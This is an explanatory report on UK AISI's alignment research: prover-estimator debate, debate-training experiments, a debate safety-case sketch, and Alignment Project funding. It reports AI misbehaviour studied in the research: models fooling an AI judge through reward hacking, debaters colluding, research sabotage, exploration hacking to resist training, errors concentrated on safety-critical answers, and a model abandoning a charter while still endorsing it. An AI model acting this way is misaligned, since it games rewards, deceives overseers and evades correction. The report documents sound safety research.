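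For this version, the final answer must not be too sensitive to the human judgements. If the probability of each judgement going one way changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K times δ, for some constant K. An honest player then wins at least three-fifths of the time, and the number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the procedure. Even with K = 1, however, the constants in the published protocol call for millions of ratings of the disputed step. The theorem describes how the number of judgements grows, but it would be a poor guide to how many an experiment needs.

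The greater drawback is that Alice has to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. For a large piece of software, she would have to explain how and why every part works, even though the judge will look at only one part. The original game was attractive because the players could argue about something enormous without writing most of it down.

A second debater may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which a single AI system convinces the judge. They cover the same kind of computation, including the steps that need human judgement.

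### Prover-estimator debate: say how likely each part is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to short debates about long arguments and gave Bob an easier job. Irving did his share of this work at the institute. Bob, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, tries to show that his probabilities are wrong:

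1. Alice states whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. If these imply a different probability for the larger claim from the one Bob gave earlier, Alice wins an amount proportional to the gap, provided she correctly said which way he was wrong. If she got the direction wrong, she loses that amount.
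5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 on it. When they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check, Alice wins or loses in the same way according to the gap between Bob's probability and the judge's verdict.

Alice also gets an opening reward, which is larger on average when Bob's first probability agrees more closely with her answer. Bob loses whatever she wins. The stakes rise each round by a factor of ρ, explained below, so that Bob loses more if he is caught late in the debate than he could have gained by lying earlier.

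Here is a small invented example with ρ set to 2. The main claim is that at least two of three trials found that a drug works. In fact all three did, and Alice says that the claim is true. The opening payment is worth up to 0.25. Gaps in the consistency check (step 4) count at half their size, and gaps in the judge's final check count in full. Alice's average winnings depend on what Bob does:

| Bob's probabilities | Opening payment | Consistency check | Judge's check | Alice's total |
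|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the main claim, 1 for each trial | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 for the main claim, 1 for each trial | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 for the main claim, 0.5 for each trial | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Bob loses least by being honest from the start. In the middle row, he falsely gives the main claim a probability of 0.5 and then tells the truth about the trials. Three certain trials make the main claim certain, so Alice receives half of the gap between 1 and 0.5. In the bottom row, he also gives each trial 0.5. His figures are consistent, because three independent trials at 0.5 imply 0.5 for the main claim, but the judge then reads the trial that Alice picks and finds that it did show the drug works.

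Now suppose Alice is lying, with an obfuscated argument of ten steps. All ten must be true for her conclusion to hold, but exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He gives each step 0.9 and adds that exactly one of them is false. His probabilities are consistent, so Alice wins nothing on consistency. If she picks a step and says that 0.9 is too low, she wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero. Bob has therefore held her total to 0 without finding the false step, whereas she could have earned 0.25 by being honest about the drug trials.

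He does need to say how the steps depend on each other. If ten steps were independent and each had a probability of 0.9, the conclusion would have a probability of about 0.35. That would contradict his earlier 0, and Alice would receive about 0.17.

### The stability assumption and the theorem

The same trick works against an honest Alice. Suppose all ten of her steps are true and Bob gives exactly the same probabilities as before. She gets no opening payment and nothing for consistency, and she wins 0.1 when the judge confirms the step she picks. Bob would have had to pay her 0.25 if he had been honest, so he does better by lying. The protocol therefore rejects arguments of this kind whether they are true or false.

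Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need true arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ times ε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The ten-step chain has a ρ of 10, because an error in any one step ruins it. The three drug trials have a ρ of only 1.5, because two of them would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong. In the paper's own example, two-thirds of a large scientific literature supports a drug, and the claim that a majority supports it has a ρ of 4.

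The main theorem covers a tree of subclaims that is d levels deep and has q branches at each split:

- **Completeness.** Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim and the tree is ρ-stable, each for all but a fraction γ of questions. Then she has an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, against any Bob, on all but a fraction 2γ of questions. In the drug example d is 1 and ρ is 2, which gives the 0.25.
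- **Soundness.** For any strategy Alice uses, honest or not, there is a Bob with not much more computing power who limits her average winnings to 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

Together these mean that Alice gets less reward for lying than for honesty. If she uses the best strategy she can find, knowing that Bob will respond as well as he can, she will answer nearly all questions correctly. When no stable argument exists, Alice's reward falls below a known level, so the developer can see that training has failed.

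Stability also makes training practical. In a tree four levels deep with ten branches at each split, if Bob guessed at random where to look, he would find a single flaw in one debate out of 10,000. If ρ is 2, a useful signal takes on the order of 16 debates.

The theorem doesn't cover a lot of sound reasoning, because most mathematical proofs are chains of steps in which one false step invalidates the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AI systems could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and reserve debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The number of branches also has to be small, because the bound on Bob's computing includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of branches. This factor is 512 for three branches and over a billion for ten.

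A more serious gap is that the proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists, not that ordinary training would find him. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities, but nobody could run this procedure because each correction requires knowing the right answers.

The theorem was also wrong as first published. The original definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the others, and the proof failed. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own. They are now co-authors of the paper, and the July 2026 version contains the correction.

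When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the result in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Beth Barnes, who had worked on the original problem, commented that the technical work impressed her. But she did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She was keener on experiments, and wanted them to test whether well-trained human judges got the right answer very reliably. Beating some alternative by a statistically significant margin would not be enough.

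### Whether debate helps human and AI judges

Few experiments have come near that standard. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the state of the research before 2025. Debate had helped human judges in some studies, and had helped AI judges when researchers improved the arguments of existing models without retraining the models. An earlier attempt to train models to debate had not made judges significantly more accurate. The 2024 paper was the first to report that such training did.

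Since then, researchers have asked how capable a judge has to be for debate to help. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used problems in code, logic and mathematics to compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer unopposed. Debate did better, but only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Pairs that met this condition included Claude Opus 4.6 debating with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. These judges were only a little weaker than the debaters, a smaller gap than a person would face when supervising a system far more capable than they are.

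People may be better at judging debates than weak models are, given the result reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). But developers would find AI judges much easier to use. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and no human could grade such attempts fast enough for training.

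Brown-Cohen and Kenton tested training with an AI judge at Google DeepMind and reported the results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model, Alice, solved competition mathematics problems, and the judge decided whether each solution was correct. The researchers had the real answers but kept them from the judge. When Alice trained against the judge alone, her true accuracy rose briefly and then fell, but her scores from the judge kept rising because she had learned to fool it. When the researchers added Bob to criticise her solutions, her accuracy rose to a higher peak and stayed there.

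Debate improved substantially on training with the judge alone, closing about 45% of the gap between that method and training with the real answers. In a hypothetical case where those two methods scored 60% and 80%, debate would score 69%.

Bob also learned to fool the judge. Bob's criticisms pointed out real mistakes, but they also used bold and capitals and claimed that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Alice's accuracy collapsed in early experiments that didn't limit the length of the criticism shown to the judge, so the researchers had to add a limit. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that Bob's behaviour matters only for its effect on Alice, since the developer discards Bob after training. But they worry that the limit could prevent Bob from explaining a subtle flaw.

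Another experiment, reported in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, suggests that Bob may not need training at all. Simon Marshall worked on it, and Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, lists him as Irving's co-author on one of the institute's posts about debate. Full training is expensive and hard to interpret, so the researchers imitated it by generating many answers and favouring those the judge rated highest. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 criticisms of every answer and 20 rebuttals of every criticism. Each question took more than 52,000 calls to the model and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the judge.

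The questions were programming tasks, formal proofs in Lean and visual puzzles. On the programming tasks and proofs, favouring answers that the judge preferred made the answers less accurate. Adding a critic largely fixed this. Also adding rebuttals improved results on the programming tasks and puzzles but worsened them on the proofs, where letting the model think for longer before answering worked better.

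Favouring the most effective criticisms, however, made no significant difference. In the theory, dishonesty stops working because Bob improves along with Alice, but in this experiment a Bob that had only been told to criticise did about as well. Arcadia Alignment suggests that the questions may have been too easy, or that Alice had not yet learned to exploit the fixed critic. Both explanations are plausible, and 28 questions are too few to rule out a small benefit.

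None of these experiments used the prover-estimator rules. UK AISI had listed a test of them, with people or current models, among its open problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran what they describe as the first complete test with trained language models. They used multiple-choice questions about long texts, with known answers, and matched the rewards carefully to the theory. The attempt failed. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory, which describes what players do once they have found their best strategies, and how gradient-based training changes a model. They do not think larger models alone would solve the problem. One failed attempt does not refute the theorem, but such a failure is a natural worry because the proof shows that a good Bob exists without showing how to train one.

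### Researchers who doubt that debate will work

Some critics think debate would solve too little even if it worked. Supporters sometimes argue that a method for getting the truth out of AI systems would solve alignment completely, because people could then ask the system what to do. Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments, rejects this argument in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He thinks it turns a modest, defensible claim about where debates end up into a much bigger one. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* presents debate as a promising method for only part of the problem.

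Another objection concerns the models' goals. A critic, in a comment filed under *Scalable oversight*, accepts that debate might work long enough to help researchers find something better, but not that it could be the basis of a solution. The theory assumes that both players are trying to win, but nothing in the game ensures this. Two models with other goals could agree to deceive the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that already misaligned models could easily collude. They propose starting debate training early, before the models are misaligned enough to try. That seems sensible, but the developer then needs other evidence that it started early enough.

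The judge is a weakness too, because people make some mistakes consistently, and a player that learns these mistakes can exploit them in every debate. Irving has called this a big issue. He gave the example of organisations that plan to use AI systems for safety research. They would need people to judge the results, but "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

The institute's alignment team has not claimed that debate will succeed. When it published its agenda, a reader commented that he did not expect debate "to pan out" but was glad that thinking about it led to smaller problems that would be useful anyway. The team agreed that it was important for some of the ideas not to depend on debate. It also mentioned exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain behaviour during training so that training never rewards or changes it. Working through debate had convinced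 the team that this might be a larger part of the alignment problem than it had thought.

This is a good answer for some of the problems on the team's list. A model could hide behaviour from almost any training method, and any method that relies on human judgement has to deal with consistent human mistakes. It is a weaker answer for the listed problems that are specific to debate. If debate fails, few people will need to know how to make prover-estimator arguments more stable, or how accurately the prover has to estimate probabilities.

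## From a debate safety case to a funded list of research problems

UK AISI's alignment team uses debate as a worked example of a general method, which the institute set out in May 2025. The team takes a proposal for aligning AI systems and asks what a developer would have to show before relying on it. It writes the answer as a safety-case sketch and looks for claims supported by little or no evidence. It then restates each gap as a problem for an existing field, such as complexity theory or cognitive science, and offers to pay specialists to work on it.

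The team works this way because alignment researchers find it hard to tell which problems matter most, since that depends on what everyone else is doing. For example, a proof about debate is of little use if the protocol takes too many resources to run. Researchers therefore tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test. A sketch shows how the problems fit together, so people can work on them separately.

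One example is "eliciting bad contexts", the problem of finding inputs on which a seemingly well-behaved model would behave badly. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks can attempt this without working out everything the network does, and debate researchers can meanwhile assume that somebody will solve it. The team thought the problems already identified could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

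### The setting of the debate sketch

Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving wrote the debate sketch, which concerns an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research. One copy answers developers' questions and cannot run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it runs experiments for perhaps twelve hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The danger is that the system might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results.

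This was the first detailed sketch to argue that a system is aligned, rather than incapable or well contained, and the first to rely mainly on theory about training. UK AISI did not think anyone could turn it into a strong argument with the techniques of 2025. Feakins and colleagues noted in March 2026 that none of the work on alignment safety cases they cited, including this sketch, had been formally peer reviewed.

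### Claim 1: the system has learned to play the game well

The developer first has to show that training has brought both players close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its strategy. A proof could show that such players exist and that Bob, who estimates the probabilities, needs only a polynomial factor more computing than Alice. Training records could show that the players have stopped improving. But players can stop improving long before they play well, for example if they only practise a few strategies against each other.

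There is little evidence that ordinary training would get past this point. Algorithms can quickly solve games of this type, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, if the game is small enough to write out as a table, but a debate in English is too large for that. Some knowledge may also be slow to turn into arguments. A system that has learned from many examples that a certain kind of experiment fails might need an enormous tree of claims to explain why. Guan and Hou's failed attempt to train models under the prover-estimator rules suggests that the team was right to worry.

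The team thought the most likely obstacle was exploration hacking, where a player deliberately avoids trying some strategies. UK AISI called this view "mostly a hunch" and left the evidence box blank.

### Claim 2: the game rewards correct answers

Players could excel at a game that rewards the wrong thing. Since nobody can check all the system's answers directly, the team compares debate with an imaginary process, M, which expands every argument and counterargument and puts each line of argument to a judge. M would take far too long to run, but if debate gives the same answers as a slightly inaccurate version of M, and those answers are mostly true, the developer can trust most of what debate produces.

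A proof now supports the link between debate and M. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the prover-estimator theorem the month after the sketch came out. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false, so the developer loses some correct answers to instability but gets no additional false ones.

The idea that M would be right has much less support. Some truths are hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project will go nowhere. M might also accept something false. Suppose Alice argues that a model is safe because it is robust and robust models are safe. In one branch of the argument she uses "robust" to mean that the model copes with spelling mistakes, and in another that it withstands attacks. A judge who sees only one branch would find nothing wrong. Cross-examination would catch her, but the prover-estimator rules do not include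 it.

M is also only as good as its judge, which in the sketch is an AI model that imitates human judgement. The developer would have to show that people judge these questions well and that the model imitates them faithfully instead of colluding with the system in training.

### Claim 3: behaviour stays similar in deployment

A system may behave differently after training because it meets unfamiliar questions, or because it was only pretending to be honest. The team's solution is for the company to keep debating the system's answers and actions while it is in use, and to retrain it regularly with the same rewards. The finished research paper gets a stricter check, in which a version of the system trained as a checker debates the paper several times. The company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

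Repeating a debate helps more with random errors than with systematic ones. If a false paper has a one-in-ten chance of passing each debate, and the debates are independent, its chance of passing three in a row is one in a thousand. More debates will not catch the paper if it passes because the judge makes the same mistake every time.

The evidence for this claim would be fairly easy to collect, since the developer mainly has to show that it has set up the retraining properly. But the developer must be able to tolerate the mistakes the system makes before the next update. Tolerating them may be reasonable for a research assistant in a sealed datacentre, but not for a system that could do something irreversible within hours.

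### Claim 4: being right most of the time is enough

Finally, the developer has to show that a system that is usually right cannot do unacceptable harm when it is wrong. The team assumes every error is as harmful as a competent saboteur could make it, then argues that successful sabotage would take more bad actions than the system can get away with.

As an invented example, suppose the system takes 10,000 actions in a run and has an error rate of 0.1%, so it makes ten errors on average. If errors occur independently, sabotage that needs fifty bad actions has a negligible chance of success, while sabotage that needs only five has about a 97% chance.

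Nobody knows the real number, but the system might need very few bad actions to produce a paper that is misleading but technically true, and continued training might teach it to do more damage with each one. The team also analysed only research sabotage, leaving malicious code and escape from the datacentre for later. Escape has looked more pressing since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

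### Asymptotic guarantees and the errors they allow

The sketch relies on an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training process yields a specified property given enough data, training and model capacity. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) described this as a middle ground between testing, which cannot cover every situation in advance, and proving that a model will never write code with a hidden back door, which seems too hard. Under this approach, mathematicians prove what the system will do once training has converged, and experimenters collect evidence that training has converged.

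The weak point of such a guarantee is that it usually allows a small error rate, ε. If ε is 0.1%, a million answers will contain about 1,000 errors. Standard learning theory treats these errors as random. If one answer in a hundred is critical to safety, random errors would affect about ten of the 10,000 critical answers. A hostile model that could choose when to fail might put all 1,000 errors there and get a tenth of the critical answers wrong, while its overall error rate stayed at 0.1%.

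The sabotage calculation has the same weakness. An average of ten bad actions per run is reassuring only if they are spread fairly evenly across runs. Over a hundred runs, a model could behave perfectly in ninety-nine and take all 1,000 bad actions in the last. Resetting the datacentre prevents one run from leaving messages for the next, but UK AISI acknowledged that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

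These errors also matter more the longer the system is in use. Let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. The team's bound on the total loss, compared with an aligned system, is on the order of:

ρk√T + ρεT

The first term comes from the delay in correcting the system, and the second from errors that remain after training. If T rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold.

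The team accepts that its third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings, where a few errors could be disastrous. It has suggested using debate to assess many candidate actions before the system takes any. It has also asked for methods of "unexploitable search", which would pick among good answers with enough randomness that a model could not steer towards the one that helps it later. In 2025 both were still ideas to investigate.

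### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries. Suppose Bob could make a devastating objection to a certain kind of lie, but uses it only once in a million debates. In a training run of 100,000 debates, there is about a 90% chance that he never uses it and so is never rewarded for it. In that case, his results level off, and the developer may conclude that he has learned all he can.

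The team finds this problem more manageable than determining whether a model is scheming, which is hard to define. If the reward is trustworthy, the developer only has to show that the model is not passing up large rewards. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her winnings hardly fall, that is some evidence that she was not holding back a better strategy. But Bob might be holding back too, which would keep her winnings high and mislead the developer.

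The research agenda called for experiments with models deliberately trained to hack exploration. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments in *Exploration Hacking* and cited the debate sketch as one reason for studying the problem. Their models resisted reinforcement learning on the targeted tasks while performing normally on related ones. Monitors could detect the resistance from the models' reasoning or from their actions alone. Training on examples of good answers quickly restored the suppressed abilities.

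That is encouraging for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a developer may have such examples. It helps less with debate, which is meant for questions where nobody has a reliable supply of good answers. The models had also been taught to resist. Jang and colleagues found that frontier models sometimes reasoned about limiting their exploration when they knew enough about their training, but were more able to devise such a strategy than inclined to use it. So exploration hacking is possible and simple forms can be detected, but a developer still cannot guarantee that it is absent.

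### Systematic human error

Judges' random mistakes should largely cancel out over a long training run, but consistent mistakes do not. The alignment team proposes assuming that people are wrong about some unknown fraction of questions, and designing a debate that reports uncertainty if that many errors could change the result.

For example, suppose an answer depends on whether most of 100 studies are sound, and people misjudge at most five. If they judge 90 to be sound, five errors can't change the answer. If they judge 52 to be sound, five errors could change it, so the debate's result should be that the answer is uncertain. The developer still has to justify the assumed limit of five errors.

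The sketch limited this problem by confining the system to AI research, where the team expected people to have less systematic bias. Three of the sketch's four authors later co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which makes this expectation look optimistic. The paper argues that alignment research involves many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what tests on today's models imply about a more capable model that nobody can safely test in the situations that matter.

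Another problem is how to combine evidence. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. The model will pass all five 0.001% of the time if the tests fail independently, but it could pass all five 10% of the time if they share the same flaw. The real figure could be anywhere in between, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing debate protocols offer no good way to find it. Prover-estimator debate requires Bob to say how claims depend on each other, but a human judge may not know whether he is right.

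Using AI systems to do alignment research could make undetected errors more common, because training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Later experiments often expose such mistakes in other sciences, but in alignment the first clear sign of one could be the release of a dangerous system. This is a serious problem for the debate sketch, because the team had offered alignment research as a valuable use of AI systems with stakes low enough for the sketch's argument to work.

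### The Alignment Project

The institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 to pay outside researchers to work on problems like these. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the initial funding at more than £15 million. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Private investors could also back companies working on alignment.

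The new fund, worth about $20 million, was large for the field. Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. But the fund was much smaller than Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research and also backs the Alignment Project.

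The other original backers included Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian AI Safety Institute joined later, and the total rose to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, more than a fifth of the total. OpenAI argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its own researchers are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many kinds of theoretical and exploratory work. It also wanted outsiders to pursue ideas that would still be useful if today's main methods stopped working.

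The institute therefore takes research money from companies whose models it tests. OpenAI said its grant would not influence the choice of projects, and the fund has many other backers. But OpenAI provides a fifth of the money, which the institute would find hard to replace if OpenAI withdrew.

More than 800 people or teams from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied in the first round. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute shortlisted 101 proposals and chose 60. The successful projects came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. If they share the whole £27 million, each will receive an average of £450,000.

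The fund covers much more than debate. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists questions by discipline, so an economist or a mathematician can quickly find the relevant ones. Projects may try to build AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, or to stop the dangerous actions that systems do attempt.

Several of the chosen projects are nevertheless relevant to gaps in the debate sketch. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a training algorithm whose end point follows a known probability distribution, which might help a developer predict which equilibrium training will reach. Researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen are studying whether models can detect when someone is testing them, which matters for the claim that behaviour stays the same after training. Their grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute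 (2026). Economists led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how incentives, and decisions about what an AI system remembers, could shape its behaviour.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, but UK AISI did not explain in its announcement how it handled this connection.

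An early result from one of the grants concerns midtraining, in which developers train a model on documents about how it should behave before they train it on specific tasks. They hope the model will absorb the principles and apply them in situations later training does not cover. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this with models that choose crews for imaginary trading ships. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, then gave it 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

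They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

Midtraining also did not reliably teach rules that were missing from later training. For two such rules, it raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than the ones researchers could reproduce from public information. Even so, developers have good reason not to rely on midtraining to make up for flaws in later training.

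The institute had planned to open a second round in summer 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme that year but expected to offer other academic grants.

### Whether the institute should fund outside research

In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argued in November that the institute should not overstretch its technical staff by "becoming a research funder". They consider those staff its most important asset and want them to focus on work that other organisations cannot do as well.

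The institute had become a funder well before then. UK AISI's *Grants* lists 20 projects on the effects of AI on society and infrastructure, chosen under its first grant scheme, and a Challenge Fund offering up to £200,000 per project. But the concern about staff time is reasonable. The alignment team helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and can advise successful ones throughout their projects. If each of the 60 projects took one day of a researcher's time a month, together they would take 720 days a year, or more than three full-time jobs.

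The team says it spends this time because somebody has to understand how the problems fit together. An ordinary science funder might pay for an excellent theorem that no safety case needs, or fund five groups to study one gap and none to study another. Pfau said the team wanted to fund "as many shots on these subproblems as possible", which makes sense when nobody knows which approach will work.

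The organisation that chooses the research does not have to be the one that pays for it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves want the institute to develop research agendas with ARIA, help set priorities and lend its technical teams. The Alignment Project already divides the work to some extent. For instance, its Canadian grants come through a programme run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation (Amii, 2026).

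Handing more of the payments and contracts to bodies like these would save the institute some administration. Its researchers would save much less time, because they would still have to define the problems, judge the proposals and advise the people doing the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's objection is therefore a better argument for outsourcing the paperwork than for giving up the choice of alignment projects.

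## What ministers asked the institute to do

Ministers described the institute's job in three documents dated 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley Park summit: a policy paper, a press release, and a letter from Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, to a House of Lords committee. Ministers did not ask for alignment research in any of them. The word "alignment" appears only in the press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, where the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, hopes for "policy alignment across the globe". But the policy paper, the fullest of the three, gave the institute broad freedom to choose its own research.

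### The policy paper of November 2023

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government defined the mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would start with three functions:

- It would evaluate advanced AI systems. The priorities were capabilities that criminals or hostile states could use, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and abilities such as deception that might lead to people losing control of a system.
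- It would "drive foundational AI safety research" by starting exploratory projects and bringing outside researchers together.
- It would help companies, governments, academics and the public exchange information, on a voluntary basis. Competition law and trade secrets limit what rival AI companies can tell each other, and the government thought the institute could act as a trusted go-between.

According to the press release, the institute's "first task" was to set up ways to test the powerful models expected in 2024 before their release. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) argued that a government body was needed because developers' own safety research followed no common standard, only governments had the sensitive knowledge needed to test for threats to national security, and governments had to understand AI better before they could regulate it well. These are good reasons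 for the state to examine models, but they don't explain why it should help invent ways of training them.

The government also set limits. The institute was "not a regulator", would not determine regulation and would not be responsible for decisions about releasing a model. Its evaluations were not meant to designate any system as "safe". The institute's safety-case templates and sketches stay within this limit because the institute leaves it to a developer to supply the evidence and to somebody else to decide whether it is good enough.

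### Research that others neglect

The government justified the research function by writing that evaluations alone "are not sufficient" to make AI development safe, because they might have fundamental limits as a way of assessing risk and because governing AI well takes more than assessing risk. Nine months later, Irving's plan for safety cases started from almost the same premise.

The premise doesn't lead only to alignment research, though. A government that distrusts tests could pay for better ones, pass a licensing law or spend the money on protecting hospitals from hackers. The policy paper's own conclusion was that the institute should study the risks of advanced AI and develop technical tools for governing it. Its Box 2 gives examples under three headings:

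- "Building products for AI governance": secure ways to prompt a model or train it further on sensitive data, techniques for finding bias or other worrying properties in training data, ways for more people to contribute to important development decisions, and methods for checking that a system complies with regulations.
- "Improving the science of evaluations": new kinds of evaluation, including ones that measure AI's diffuse effects on society, research into what claims an evaluation can support, and work on the tendency of evaluators to underestimate a system's abilities.
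- "Novel approaches to safer AI systems": studies of how new capabilities emerge, including the effects of training on synthetic data, ways to reduce the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants, and good practice for developing and releasing AI, including open-source models.

Safety cases are not on this list, but some of the work behind them is. Much of the cyber template is about what claims an evaluation can support, and its rule about extra training before a test addresses the worry that the test might underestimate a model's abilities. An official reading Box 2 in 2023 could reasonably have expected something like the template, though not under that name.

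The same official would have had no reason to expect a team working on debate. The terms "alignment", "scalable oversight" and "safety case" appear nowhere in the policy paper, and "debate" appears only in its everyday sense, in a note about disputed definitions. But the paper contains a promise, under the third heading, that the institute would do fundamental safety research where promising directions were "underexplored by other actors".

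Debate met that condition only on a loose reading, in that few people anywhere were doing such work. Elsewhere in the paper, the government wrote more strictly that the institute would focus on research that others in academia or industry could not or did not take forward. Debate does not fit that description, because OpenAI researchers had proposed it and a team at Google DeepMind was working on its theory that same month. Many other subjects would also have met the looser condition. The institute could have set up a large team on filter bubbles, which the paper mentioned, and followed its instructions at least as faithfully.

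The mandate therefore allowed alignment research but didn't specifically ask for it. The government seems to have left the choice open on purpose, since it called the three functions "initial" and expected the institute to consult outside partners on its first research agenda. Ministers don't normally pick research topics, so nobody should expect a policy paper to mention prover-estimator games. But AI researchers had been using the word "alignment" for years, and a government that particularly wanted such research could have included it in a list that also mentioned personalised assistants.

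Some of the paper's wording fits poorly with the research that followed. In her foreword, Donelan promised to move the discussion away from "the speculative and philosophical" and towards the scientific and empirical, but the debate safety-case sketch is openly speculative. A mission to minimise surprise also fits forecasting and testing better than designing a training method. But the government defined AI safety as including the "prevention, and mitigation" of harms, which is broad enough to cover almost any attempt to make a model safer.

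### The change of government in 2024

Labour won the general election in July 2024, and the institute published its safety-case programme the following month. The work was already under way by then, so the new ministers, who let the programme continue, are unlikely to have started it.

The Conservatives had also promised to fund the institute each year until the end of the decade at the taskforce's 2024/25 level, as long as it could show that it still needed that much. Labour committed to keep funding it in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for using AI to grow the economy, according to Assured (2025). Both promises covered the institute as a whole, so they show that two governments wanted a body that understood advanced AI, but not that either wanted it to work on alignment.

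### The new name and the turn to security

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, three days after an international AI summit in Paris (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*). Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that the name "better reflects" the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

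Kyle also presented security as a condition for economic growth. His written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), described the government's plans for creating wealth with AI and added that "none of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks". The name therefore suited a government that wanted to sound enthusiastic about AI while keeping a body focused on its risks.

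In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry). Computer Weekly reported that the institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

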